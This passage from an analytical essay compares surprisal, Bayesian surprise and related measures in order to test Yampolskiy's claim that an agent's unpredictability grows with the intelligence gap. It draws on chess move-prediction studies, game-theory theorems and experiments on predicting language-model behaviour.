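Surprisal is the useful measure for someone who has to act on a guess about the agent's next move, such as a goalkeeper facing a penalty, because it includes every reason the guess might be wrong. Expected Bayesian surprise is more useful for deciding whether to keep watching the agent, as a scout does when choosing which matches to attend.

Both sides can accept that the coin-tosser's next move is a 50-50 guess and that the predictor will learn nothing from seeing it. No further observation would settle whether to call such an agent "unpredictable", so that part of the dispute is about what the word means.

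When people call something unpredictable, they seem to mean something closer to high surprisal than to high Bayesian surprise. In *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences*, average surprisal was a good predictor of how unpredictable people said a sequence was, and Bayesian surprise was a much poorer one. The study used approximations of both measures, and another version of Bayesian surprise might do better. Surprisal also fits Yampolskiy's definition of unpredictability better here, since nobody can consistently predict the flips of a fair coin.

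Whether an agent really acts at random is a fact about the agent, but a predictor who has never thought of the right pattern can't learn it from these measures. If she is certain that the agent is tossing a fair coin, she gets 1 bit of surprisal per move and no Bayesian surprise, even if its moves follow the digits of π.

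## Does surprise grow with the gap in intelligence?

Yampolskiy proposed, as a heuristic, that an agent surprises a predictor in proportion to how much more intelligent the agent is, but he gave no evidence. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, a forum essay, describes earlier arguments for unpredictability as "brief and rather informal", though it is sympathetic to the idea. Researchers can now check part of the claim using chess records and experiments on language models.

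### What "proportionate" would require

If surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence, doubling the gap doubles the surprise, and no gap means no surprise. That relationship makes sense only on a scale where we can compare differences. There is no agreed scale of that kind for intelligence in general, but chess ratings come close. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) write in *Maia-2* that a player rated 200 points higher wins roughly 75% of the time. The website they studied has players 2,600 points apart, which is 13 such steps.

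Surprise can rise in proportion to the gap over a range that wide only if it rises slowly. If each step added 1 bit of surprisal per move, the weakest predictor would average 13 bits when watching the strongest players, as if she gave each of their moves about one chance in 8,000. But if a position has 30 legal moves, she can hold her surprisal to 4.9 bits by giving each a probability of 1/30. Her average Bayesian surprise can't exceed her average surprisal, so it has the same ceiling. A proportional rise over all 13 steps would therefore have to be less than 0.38 bits per step.

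The heuristic also gives strange results when the predictor is at least as able as the agent. Evenly matched chess players often surprise each other, although the gap between them is zero. If the predictor is stronger, the gap is negative, but surprisal and KL divergence can't be negative. We could say that a stronger predictor is never surprised, but then a grandmaster should foresee every move a beginner makes. We could instead ignore the direction of the gap, but then the beginner's moves should surprise the grandmaster as much as hers surprise the beginner.

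A fair test must also use the same predictor for every agent, with the same amount of experience with each. Bayesian surprise fades with experience, which *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) lists among the measure's limitations. A predictor who has watched a strong player for a thousand games and a weak one for ten may therefore register less Bayesian surprise at the strong player's moves just because she has seen more of that player's games.

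### Two spectators at the same game

The answer also depends on the choice of measure. Suppose two people watch a strong chess player make a move. One is a competent player who thinks one of three equally likely plans explains the game so far. The move has a probability of 0.8 under one plan and 0.1 under each of the others, so she gives it an overall probability of 1/3, and its surprisal is 1.58 bits. After the move, her credences in the plans are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and her Bayesian surprise is 0.66 bits.

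The other spectator is a novice. She has heard of the same three plans but doesn't know which moves serve which plan, so she gives each of the 30 legal moves a probability of 1/30 under all of them. The move has a surprisal of 4.9 bits for her, but its Bayesian surprise is zero because it is equally likely under every plan and so doesn't change her credences.

The novice is further from the player in ability, and she gets three times as much surprisal but no Bayesian surprise at all. Adding two more spectators shows what can happen in between:

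| Spectator | Credence in the real plan | Probability of the move under each plan | Surprisal (bits) | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.98 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Competent player | 0.33 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.58 | 0.66 |
| Weak player | 0.33 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.91 | 0.08 |
| Novice | 0.33 | 1/30 under each | 4.91 | 0 |

Surprisal rises all the way down the table, while Bayesian surprise rises and then falls. The initial rise depends on assuming that the expert has already worked out the plan, and that the competent player hasn't but still knows which moves each plan calls for. Bayesian surprise then falls for spectators who know neither. If every spectator were sure of the plan, and only their knowledge of the moves declined down the table, Bayesian surprise would stay near zero throughout.

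The novice's Bayesian surprise is zero because she spreads her probabilities evenly. A beginner with definite but naive ideas can have a lot. Suppose she is 90% sure that the player always attacks and gives 10% to the player being patient. A quiet move has a probability of 0.01 if the player always attacks and 0.2 if the player is patient. If the player makes the quiet move, its surprisal is 5.1 bits and its Bayesian surprise is 1.44 bits, more than twice the competent player's. So a large gap in ability can raise or lower Bayesian surprise, depending on whether the weaker predictor has no definite expectations or mistaken ones.

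### When skill makes an agent easier to predict

Surprisal doesn't always rise with the gap either, because the more skilled agent can be the more predictable one. If X has two marks in a row in tic-tac-toe and O has one mark elsewhere, six squares are empty and O has to block or lose on the next turn. A good player blocks, as anyone who knows the game would expect. A player who picks squares at random blocks one time in six, and each of its possible moves has a surprisal of 2.58 bits.

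Skill narrows a player's choice to the best moves, but many moves may be equally good. With correct play, tic-tac-toe is a draw wherever X starts, so a perfect player could open on any of the nine squares. If it chose each square with equal probability, its first move would have a surprisal of 3.17 bits, the same as a random player's.

In chess, some positions have only one good move. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used a chess program's estimate of the chance of winning to measure how much better the best move was than the second best. The larger the difference, the more often their models predicted the move a person made. When the difference is large, the best move is often obvious, such as taking back a piece. The models also predicted good moves more often than bad ones, and did worst on blunders. Strong players blunder less, which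 is a reason to expect their play to be easier to predict.

But a forced move helps only a predictor who can see that it is forced. When the one winning move is a queen sacrifice, another master can predict it with certainty, while a beginner would give it almost no probability. Average surprisal is the agent's entropy plus the prediction gap. Greater skill can lower the entropy by making a player more consistent, but it can also widen the prediction gap because a weak predictor misses the player's reasons. The mathematics doesn't determine which effect is larger.

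Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, reaches a similar view. He calls an agent uncontainable when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds. The classic example is an agent smarter than us, but he thinks a less competent agent could also be uncontainable if it searched among options that people handle badly. A perfect tic-tac-toe player is containable despite its skill, as long as it can't do anything outside the game. He suspects that the richness of the domain matters, and the real world is much richer than tic-tac-toe.

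### What the theorems prove

Two mathematical results about the limits of prediction seem at first to support the heuristic. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) considers predictors that are computer programs. Each one reads an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses each symbol before reading it. It has learned to predict the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however much time, memory and data it uses. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is defined in the same way.

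Every such predictor fails completely on some sequence:

1. Run the predictor and see what it guesses for the first symbol.
2. Output the opposite.
3. Do the same for the next symbol, and so on forever.

The predictor gets every symbol wrong. The program that generates this sequence is the predictor plus a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor able to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must therefore have a complexity of roughly n bits or more. If it were much simpler, the sequence it always gets wrong would be among those it can learn. Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly more complex than n bits can learn them all.

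This would resemble the heuristic if complexity were the same as intelligence, but they are very different. A short chess program could play perfectly by searching every line of play to the end of the game, although in practice it would never finish computing its first move. A record of a million coin tosses is extremely complex but shows no skill.

The theorem is also about predicting all sequences up to some complexity, which is much harder than predicting one. A program that always guesses 0 can learn sequences far more complex than itself, such as a long random string followed by 0s forever. The sequence that defeats a predictor is only slightly more complex than the predictor, so even on Legg's scale, total failure requires almost no gap. A predictor that states probabilities would also fail, because a program that always outputs the symbol the predictor rates as less likely would keep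 the predictor's average surprisal at about 1 bit or more.

Legg's result on speed further weakens the link to real agents. One fixed, simple predictor can learn any sequence whose nth symbol, for all large enough n, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to generate. It tries short programs until it settles on one that fits. The only sequences that need a complex predictor are therefore ones that no practical machine could produce. An agent that follows a fixed program and acts in reasonable time doesn't produce such a sequence, so the simple predictor could learn its actions. But the predictor needs too much computation for anyone to use it in practice.

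The other result concerns players who are equally rational. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) starts with matching pennies but changes the prizes. If both players show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If the coins differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips, depending on who shows heads. Each player knows their own tastes but not the other's.

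Suppose A wants to match B's coin, and B wants to avoid a match. If A predicts that B will show tails, A shows tails for certain. If B predicts well, B foresees this and shows heads, so A's prediction was wrong. They can both be right only if at least one of them acts at random. But a rational player does that only when both options are worth exactly the same to them, given their forecast. If the values they place on the outcomes could fall anywhere in a continuous range, the probability of an exact tie is zero, so at least one of them predicts badly in every round.

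This argument assumes that the players ignore the future, but Foster and Young extend it to patient players who learn from past moves in any way they like. They prove it for two-player games where one side's gain is nearly the other's loss, and where every equilibrium of the original game requires both players to randomize over all their actions. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the opponent's true ones doesn't go to zero. In the working version, they claim that these failures occur in almost every round, but in the published abstract they claim only "a positive fraction" of rounds.

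If the squared error persists, so does the prediction gap. The players are equally intelligent, yet they remain unpredictable to each other, which couldn't happen if surprise were strictly proportional to the gap in intelligence. The theorem doesn't cover the case where one player is cleverer. It also applies only to the players, and Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may see regular patterns in how often each action occurs.

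Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had shown earlier that Bayesian players learn to predict each other if each gives some probability in advance to the strategy the other is using. John Nachbar objected that this condition is hard to meet. For example, two players might each believe the other is tossing a biased coin and try to learn the bias. Each will respond to the current estimate by playing one side for certain, so both are wrong that the other is tossing a coin.

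### Chess players of different strengths

The most direct evidence comes from chess. In McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's project, researchers sorted games from the website Lichess into nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900. They drew 10,000 games from each band and left out opening moves and moves made in a hurry, which gave about 500,000 positions per band. They then trained nine neural networks, called Maia, to predict the next human move, each using 12 million games from a single band.

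They compared these networks with two programs built to win, Stockfish and Leela. Such a program "predicts" a move only in the sense that it would have made the same one, which is how Yudkowsky tried to guess Kasparov's moves. Tang and colleagues later repeated the comparison with a wider range of players. The figures are the percentage of moves each predictor got right:

| Predictor | Players rated up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Over 2000 |
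|---|---|---|---|
| Maia trained on 1100s | 51.5 | 49.1 | 45.9 |
| Maia trained on 1500s | 50.8 | 52.6 | 50.8 |
| Maia trained on 1900s | 48.5 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| Leela, strong version | 40.0 | 44.3 | 47.8 |
| Stockfish, searching 15 moves deep | 36.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 |

How well a fixed predictor does on stronger players therefore depends on the predictor. The network trained on the weakest players does worse on stronger ones, as the heuristic implies. Stockfish does better on stronger players, but it plays far better than any of them, so the gap shrinks as the players improve. Both results fit the idea that predictors do best on players close to their own level, whether those players are stronger or weaker than the predictor.

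Other results don't fit even this version. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested Stockfish at 15 search depths, and the deepest was better than the shallow ones at predicting almost everyone, including weak players. Searching deeper made the program stronger and widened the gap, yet its predictions improved. The Maia networks also predicted human moves better than both winning programs at every level they were trained on. That advantage comes from training on human games and has little to do with how well the predictor plays.

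Agreement rates between programs point the same way. A strong version of Leela, which the project rated 3200 on Leela's own scale, chose the same move as the 2700 version 62% of the time. Agreement fell to 48% with the 2200 version, 36% with the 1600 and 28% with the 1000. Within one family, the chance of a match falls steadily as the gap widens. But the strong Leela agreed with the deepest Stockfish on only 47% of moves, and with the Maia trained on 1900-rated amateurs on 63%. Agreement is also symmetric, so if two players each predict the other by naming their own preferred move, the stronger is wrong as often as the weaker.

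All these figures count correct guesses, which is a cruder measure than surprisal because it ignores how confident the predictor was. Tang and colleagues also report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal. Converted back into bits per move, their results are:

| Predictor | Players rated up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Over 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia trained on 1100s | 2.34 | 2.48 | 2.59 |
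| Maia trained on 1500s | 2.32 | 2.41 | 2.46 |
| Maia trained on 1900s | 2.15 | 2.24 | 2.28 |
| Maia-2 | 2.10 | 1.96 | 2.01 |

For the network trained on 1100-rated players, surprisal grows with the strength of the player, but the relationship is far from proportional. Surprisal is already 2.34 bits for the group that includes players at the network's own level, and it is only a quarter of a bit, or 11%, higher for players rated over 2000. Much of the 2.34 bits presumably comes from human variety, since different people with the same rating make different moves. Tang and colleagues add that the same person won't always repeat a move in the same position.

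For the network trained on 1900-rated players, which group is harder to predict depends on the measure. The network predicts the strongest group's moves correctly more often than the weakest group's, but its surprisal is also higher for the strongest group. Tang and colleagues used different sets of positions for the two measures, which may explain some of this. The same pattern can also occur on a single set of positions, if the predictor is right more often for the strongest group but gives very low probabilities to the moves it misses.

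Maia-2 is a single network that takes both players' ratings and the position as input. Its surprisal is lower for the two stronger groups of players than for the weakest. So when a predictor is given the players' rough skill level and has been trained on many games at that level, better players' moves are slightly less surprising.

Later work supports this. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) presents a move-predicting network that takes as input a plain-language description of the players, often including their ratings. Its accuracy and the probability it gave to the move played both generally rose with the players' ratings, which Siu and Istead attribute to stronger players being more consistent. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) raised the record accuracy for predicting human moves from 55.9% to 57.1% on 884,049 positions from fast games. It improved on earlier models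 more for higher-rated players, so at least some of the earlier difficulty in predicting strong players was due to weaknesses in the predictors.

These studies are flawed tests of the heuristic because they draw each group's positions from that group's own games. Strong players reach different positions from weak ones, and moves are easier to predict in some positions than in others. The studies also measured accuracy, surprisal, or the probability given to the move played, rather than Bayesian surprise.

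### Weaker and stronger language models

Language models are agents with a wider range of abilities, and several recent experiments have tried to predict what they will do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing the heuristic. It asked language models to judge probabilities and make decisions in three domains, then used a statistical model to infer each language model's underlying beliefs from one kind of answer and predict the other. The method was the same for every language model, so only the agent's ability changed.

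The more capable models were much easier to predict. For them, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance index of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions also explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the strong models' answers, but far less for weak models. The strong models came closer to a rule of acting whenever a belief passed some threshold, while the weak ones were noisier. As in tic-tac-toe, the more coherent agents acted less randomly. But the observer here is a statistical formula with no obvious level of intelligence, so the result is better evidence on whether ability makes an agent erratic than on whether surprise grows with the gap in intelligence.

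Other experiments compare predictors of different ability. *RPRA* (2026) measured how accurately models could predict the scores that another model, acting as a judge, would give their answers. Smaller models typically did as badly as random guessing or worse, and models that reason at length before answering often did better, though results varied widely between datasets. This fits one part of the heuristic, that weaker predictors make more mistakes.

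A model has no reliable advantage in predicting itself, though this should be the easiest case because the gap in intelligence is zero. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested models from five families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on predicting whether their own and each other's answers would be correct. Self-prediction gave no consistent benefit in accuracy, calibration or how well the predictions separated right answers from wrong ones. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a stronger model trained for the task could predict a weaker model's behavior better than the weaker model could, although another pair of models showed some advantage in predicting themselves.

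*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) predicted a given model's behavior by averaging the measured behavior of other models, without asking the model anything. The average had a correlation of only 0.37 with what the models did, but it still beat the best method the paper constructed for having models predict themselves. Data on similar agents was also more useful in chess, where networks trained on human games predicted people's moves better than much stronger players did.

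Extra information can help weak predictors and hurt strong ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave five models, from the small Gemma-3-12B to the far more capable Opus 4.8, a record of another model's behavior, asked them to predict its answers to altered questions, and again measured accuracy. Explanations from a specially trained target model made the weak predictors more accurate and the strong ones less so, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

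In *Neural Transparency* (2025), human participants predicted how strongly a chatbot would show various traits under instructions they had written themselves. Their estimates correlated with the chatbot's measured traits, but they overestimated the desirable ones and underestimated flattery. Their errors came more from wrong expectations than from having none, like those of the beginner who expects every player to attack. Such predictors could have high Bayesian surprise if they watched the chatbot at work, but the study compared ratings and didn't measure how beliefs changed.

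A predictor can also be too capable to match human predictions. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) argues for weakening the language models used to study how people predict the next word, partly because the models may rely on far more memory than a reader has. Such a model may easily predict a word that surprises a person. This supports the version of the heuristic in which the direction of the gap doesn't matter, and counts against the version in which a stronger predictor foresees everything.

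### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test the heuristic properly with existing tools. They could set one chess program to perhaps ten strengths and rate the versions by playing them against one another. Each version would choose its moves with known probabilities, so researchers could calculate its entropy and the prediction gap exactly. All the versions would face the same positions.

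The predictors would also cover a range of strengths, including some above the strongest agent, and each would train on the same number of games. They would assign probabilities to moves, not just name one. Calculating Bayesian surprise also requires a fixed list of hypotheses. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) has a possible starting point, with a separate move model for each of seven skill groups. It also infers a player's group from the first 16 half-moves with up to 31.7% accuracy, compared with 14% for a random guess. With seven equally likely hypotheses, the expected total Bayesian surprise can't exceed about 2.8 bits, so the comparison should use the same number of early moves for every agent. Repeating it with a list of possible plans would show whether the result depends on what the hypotheses describe.

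One control would replace each agent's actions with random draws from the predictor's forecast, as in the Kasparov thought experiment. If surprisal stays the same after the replacement, it isn't a sign of intelligence. A version with language models could build on two studies. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) averages the accuracy of five predictor models for each model they predict. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had people and language models predict three models' answers to 50 items with seven follow-up questions each. In both studies, the predictors would need to give probabilities.

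The researchers would then plot average Bayesian surprise against the difference in rating. The heuristic is right if the points lie on a straight line through zero, with about the same slope for every predictor. If the points rise and then fall, as in the example of the four spectators, the heuristic is wrong about Bayesian surprise even if surprisal keeps growing. If the prediction gap gives the straight line instead, Yampolskiy was right about intelligence but chose the wrong measure. If two predictors of equal strength but different training get very different curves, the surprise comes mostly from what they have learned about the agent rather than how intelligent they are.

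## Can the predictor's beliefs be specified well enough to measure surprise?

To calculate Bayesian surprise, we need the predictor's hypotheses, her credence in each one, and the probability of the action under each one. The examples so far have supplied these. Real predictors may be stubborn, may have left out the true hypothesis, or may be unable to work out what their beliefs imply. There is also disagreement about the formula, even when the predictor's beliefs are clear.

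### Prior first or posterior first

Itti and Baldi put the posterior first in the KL divergence, while Baldi's earlier paper and the survey by Modirshanechi and colleagues put the prior first. Both versions are called "Bayesian surprise", so two papers can give different numbers for the same change in beliefs.

The order of the prior and posterior in the KL divergence hardly matters when beliefs change only slightly. For example, if a predictor starts with a uniform prior over the agent's chance of going left and then sees seven lefts in ten moves, another left scores 0.029 bits with the posterior first and 0.031 bits with the prior first.

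It matters a great deal when an action almost rules something out. Suppose the agent has a favorite direction, and the predictor thinks it is equally likely to be left or right. The agent's first move always has a surprisal of 1 bit, but its Bayesian surprise depends on how often she thinks the agent departs from its favorite:

| Chance of departing from the favorite | Posterior first (bits) | Prior first (bits) |
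|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.92 | 2.33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.99 | 3.98 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 8.97 |
| Never | 1 | infinite |

The values approach 1 bit, which is all the uncertainty she had, when the posterior comes first, but they grow without limit when the prior comes first. She could watch the agent for years without learning whether it departs from its favorite move once in a million moves or never, yet with the prior first, this difference changes her surprise at the first move from 9 bits to infinity.

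To see where the infinity comes from, compare the earlier formula for Bayesian surprise with its prior-first counterpart:

posterior first = surprisal − posterior average of the hypotheses' surprisals

prior first = prior average of the hypotheses' surprisals − surprisal

If the agent goes left, that action has infinite surprisal under "always right". This hypothesis has zero posterior weight, so it drops out of the first average, but its prior weight of one half makes the second average infinite.

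With the posterior first, an action's surprise never exceeds its surprisal, which is a good reason to prefer that direction for agents that choose from a list of actions. Baldi thought the asymmetry unimportant in most cases and easy to remove by making the divergence symmetric, but the usual way of doing that is to add the two directions, and the sum is still infinite whenever the prior-first value is. A better defense of putting the prior first is that a careful predictor never treats anything as impossible, which keeps the value finite. Even then, an action she gave a probability of one half can score 9 bits.

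It isn't always obvious which beliefs count as the prior, either. Suppose the predictor is 90% sure that the agent has been "mostly left", but thinks there is a 10% chance before each move that it picks its habits afresh, with even odds. Her credence that it will be "mostly left" on the next move is then 86%. If it goes right, her credence falls to 41%. The Bayesian surprise is 0.80 bits measured from 86% and 1.06 bits measured from 90%. Modirshanechi and colleagues define both versions, and consider the first closer to the original idea and the second more intuitive for neuroscience. Measuring from 86% is better for an agent's unpredictability, because measuring from 90% also counts the drop from 90% to 86%, which the agent did not cause.

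### A different quantity with the same name

A commenter on the forum LessWrong recommended "Bayesian surprise" as the formal version of Yudkowsky's idea, but was describing the prediction gap, which compares forecasts of actions with the truth. Bayesian surprise compares credences in hypotheses at two different times.

Either the prediction gap or Bayesian surprise can be zero while the other is not. Suppose a predictor is certain that Kasparov picks evenly among all 37 legal moves, when he really picks evenly among the best five. Her prediction gap is log₂ (37/5), or 2.89 bits, on every move. Her Bayesian surprise is zero because she considers no other hypothesis. Now take the predictor who thinks an agent always goes left, always goes right or tosses a coin, with credences of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the agent is tossing a coin, her first forecast is right, so her prediction gap is zero.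 But the agent's first move rules out one hypothesis and gives her 0.5 bits of Bayesian surprise.

Bayesian surprise and the gap are easy to confuse because they have the same average if we average over the predictor's own beliefs. The averages differ when those beliefs are wrong, and a weak player's beliefs about a strong one are likely to be wrong. Someone who mistakes a claim about the gap for one about Bayesian surprise will expect a superhuman player to keep changing the weak player's beliefs about it forever.

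### When the predictor is too sure

A predictor with strong beliefs can be wrong repeatedly without much Bayesian surprise. Suppose she started with the uniform prior and has watched 1,000 moves, 700 of them to the left. If the agent then goes right 100 times in a row, her surprisal over those moves totals about 159 bits, but her Bayesian surprise totals 0.14 bits. That is half of what a predictor who starts with the same prior and has seen no moves gets from the first move alone.

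Her score is low partly because she scores one move at a time. If she updates on all 100 moves at once, her Bayesian surprise is about 13 bits. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift in belief, so 100 small steps score about a hundredth as much in total as one step of the same overall length. Scoring actions in batches is therefore an easy partial remedy, but it doesn't help her understand the agent. After the 100 moves she still gives "right" a probability of only 36%, because she considers only hypotheses in which the agent's habits never change.

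*Mutual Information Surprise* calls such an observer "stubborn" and illustrates the problem with the physicist Samuel Ting's discovery of the J particle, which lived unusually long for its class. One such observation would barely shift a physicist's beliefs about particle lifetimes, so Bayesian surprise would be low and a major discovery would look like a mere anomaly. A Bayesian can answer that this physicist has the wrong list of hypotheses. Someone who gave even a small credence to "this is a new kind of particle" would have changed her mind dramatically. That seems right, but it relies on whoever writes the list to include the right hypotheses, and several researchers have preferred to change the measure.

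Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2018), in *Balancing New against Old Information*, proposed "confidence-corrected surprise". It compares the predictor's current credences with those of a naive observer who began with no opinion and has seen only the latest action:

confidence-corrected surprise of a = Σ P(h) log₂ (P(h) / N(h | a))

Here N(h | a) is the naive observer's posterior. In the left-right example, a naive observer who sees "right" gives "mostly left" a credence of 0.1. By this measure, the surprise of that move is 3.21 bits for a predictor who was 99% sure of "mostly left" and 0.74 bits for one who was undecided. Bayesian surprise is instead higher for the undecided predictor, at 0.53 bits compared with 0.15.

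In the paper's example, three colleagues are waiting to hear which of four candidates will be the next chief executive. One thinks candidate 1 has a 75% chance and candidate 2 has 25%. Another has no opinion and gives each candidate 25%. If candidate 2 wins, both have a surprisal of 2 bits, but Faraji et al. think the one with a favorite ought to be more surprised, and on their measure that person scores 1.19 bits more. With these numbers, Bayesian surprise is the same for both people, whichever direction the divergence is taken in, because both gave candidate 2 the same probability and the result was equally likely under every losing hypothesis. Faraji et al. suggest that Bayesian surprise would also be higher for the one with a favorite, after a tedious update of both people's beliefs. Since it isn't, the example supports their new measure better than they claim.

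The correction is quick to calculate, because the predictor doesn't have to work out her own posterior. But it has a serious drawback for anyone who watches an agent for long. After 1,000 moves, the predictor's beliefs are so sharply focused that they are far from those of a naive observer who has seen one move, whatever the agent does. Even a routine "left" scores 3.58 bits for her, and that figure rises by about 1.7 bits with every tenfold increase in her experience, whereas Bayesian surprise fades as she learns. The measure can also be infinite if the naive posterior is zero somewhere, because current beliefs come first in the divergence.

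Faraji and colleagues also derived a learning rule to go with it. A predictor who follows the rule makes each new credence proportional to

P(a | h)^γ × P(h)^(1−γ)

where γ is between 0 and 1 and rises with her surprise. At 0 she ignores the new action, and at 1 she forgets everything else. With γ at 0.5, the predictor who was 99% sure of "mostly left" drops to 77% after one "right", while Bayes' rule leaves her at 92%. This cures her stubbornness, but she is no longer a Bayesian, and the arguments for conditionalization don't cover her.

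*Bayes factor surprise* takes a different approach and asks whether the agent has changed. It divides the probability the predictor would have given the action before she knew anything about the agent by the probability she gives it now:

Bayes factor surprise of a = P₀(a) / P(a)

Modirshanechi and colleagues show how she can use it. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance before each move that the agent starts afresh with new habits. She now gives "right" a probability of 0.001, but at the start she would have given it 0.5. If the agent goes right, the ratio of these probabilities is 500, and she should raise her credence that the agent has started afresh from 1% to about 83%. Her new beliefs about the agent are then a mixture of what a fresh observer would conclude from this one move, weighted 83%, and the ordinary update, weighted 17%.

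This measure also handles an agent that stands still once in a thousand turns. Standing still is as improbable now as it was at the start, so the ratio is 1 and doesn't indicate a change. But the predictor needs a meaningful starting forecast. If that forecast gave every action the same probability, the ratio ranks actions exactly as surprisal does, and Modirshanechi and colleagues point out that experiments of this kind can't distinguish the two measures.

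Postdictive surprise, the change in the predictor's forecast, also has a simple formula. With x standing for the possible next actions, and the later forecast first, it is:

postdictive surprise of a = Σ P(x | a) log₂ (P(x | a) / P(x))

Its advantage is that nobody has to list or compare hypotheses, only forecasts. As a remedy for stubbornness it makes things worse. A change in credences moves the forecast by less than it moves the credences, so in examples like these postdictive surprise can't exceed Bayesian surprise, and it fades faster. For the predictor who has seen 700 lefts in 1,000 moves, the measures compare as follows:

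| Measure | "Left" | "Right" |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal (bits) | 0.52 | 1.74 |
| Bayesian surprise (bits) | 0.0003 | 0.0017 |
| Confidence-corrected surprise (bits) | 3.58 | 4.80 |
| Postdictive surprise (bits) | 0.0000003 | 0.0000017 |
| Bayes factor surprise (a ratio) | 0.71 | 1.66 |

*Mutual Information Surprise* makes a more radical proposal. It gives up on scoring single observations and looks at how closely outputs depend on inputs. For an agent, an input would be the situation it faces and an output would be what it does. The mutual information between the two is high if knowing the situation tells you a lot about the action. The new measure is the change in this quantity, estimated from records, when m new observations join n old ones:

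mutual information surprise = Î(n + m) − Î(n)

If the true mutual information hasn't changed, the difference should lie, with probability at least 1 − ρ, within this range:

log ((m + n) / n) ± √(2m log (2/ρ)) × log (m + n) / (m + n)

With 100 old observations, 20 new ones and ρ at 0.1, the range is about −0.25 to 0.62 in natural logarithms. A value above the range means outputs now depend more closely on inputs, and a value below it means they depend less closely.

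The tests used a simple rule in which the output is the last digit of a whole-number input. After 100 initial samples, the measure fell below its range when the new outputs were random digits, and rose above it when inputs from a new region produced outputs never seen before. Surprisal and "Bayesian surprise", which in this comparison was the postdictive kind, fluctuated or drifted, with no natural threshold for raising an alarm. In a simulation of mobile sensors mapping air pollution, a policy based on the new measure reduced the average error of four sampling methods by 24% to 76%.

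The policy needs at least two new observations before it can react, so the measure can't show how surprising a single action was. The derivation also assumes far fewer observations than possible outputs, but the tests had 100 or more observations and usually ten outputs, so they needed an adjustment. A larger problem is that the formula no longer includes the predictor's beliefs. Two people with the same records get the same score, however different their expectations. The score also depends on which situations they happen to record. In another test, 100 repeats of a single input drove the measure below its range, although the rule connecting inputs to outputs had not changed. The measure is useful to an engineer who wants to know whether a system is still learning, but it doesn't show how unpredictable an agent is to a particular predictor.

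### Actions nobody thought of

All these measures take the list of hypotheses as given, and surprise can fade whether the list is good or bad. Baldi concedes that how people decide that their whole set of models needs replacing "remains elusive to modeling".

The difficulty is greatest when the agent does something that has zero probability under every hypothesis. Suppose the predictor has only ever considered that the agent might go left or right, and the agent climbs over a fence. To update by Bayes' rule, she would multiply each prior credence by P(a | h) / P(a), which is now zero divided by zero. Her surprisal is infinite, but her Bayesian surprise is undefined because she has no posterior.

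If we replace the zeros with tiny probabilities, the Bayesian surprise depends on their relative sizes, even as they shrink toward zero. If "mostly left" and "mostly right" give climbing the same tiny probability, the Bayesian surprise is zero. If "mostly right" makes climbing a thousand times more likely than "mostly left" does, the Bayesian surprise is 0.99 bits. Her original beliefs don't determine which replacement is correct.

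The LessWrong commenter argued from cases like this that an AI that had improved itself far beyond people would cause "infinite surprise", because it would give meaningful probabilities to ideas that people can't conceive of. The prediction gap is indeed infinite if an agent has any chance of doing something the predictor considers impossible, but the agent needs very little intelligence for this to happen. A novice who has never heard of castling has an infinite prediction gap when she watches another novice who might castle. An infinite gap is therefore evidence that the predictor left something out, but not that the agent is clever.

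The commenter's example also suggests a way to avoid infinite surprise. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, might have foreseen trackballs but given no probability to voice control. The commenter thought Engelbart might have done better predicting broad concepts than particular devices. For example, he could have forecast with some confidence that people would find easier ways to give computers instructions. Whether his surprise is infinite therefore depends on how specifically we describe the outcome.

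A predictor can also keep a catch-all hypothesis, "something I haven't thought of". If she gives it a credence of 1% and the agent then does something that all her other hypotheses rule out, her credence in the catch-all rises to 100% and her Bayesian surprise is 6.64 bits. Bayesian surprise is easier to calculate than surprisal here, because it doesn't depend on what probability the catch-all gave to that particular action, as long as it wasn't zero. But the catch-all is then her only remaining hypothesis, and it makes no definite forecast for the next turn.

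In Yudkowsky's terms, a strong chess program is cognitively uncontainable on the board for a novice, though she knows it won't reach out and knock the board over. She can avoid zero probabilities by listing every legal move and giving each one some chance, even if she can't imagine the plans behind them.

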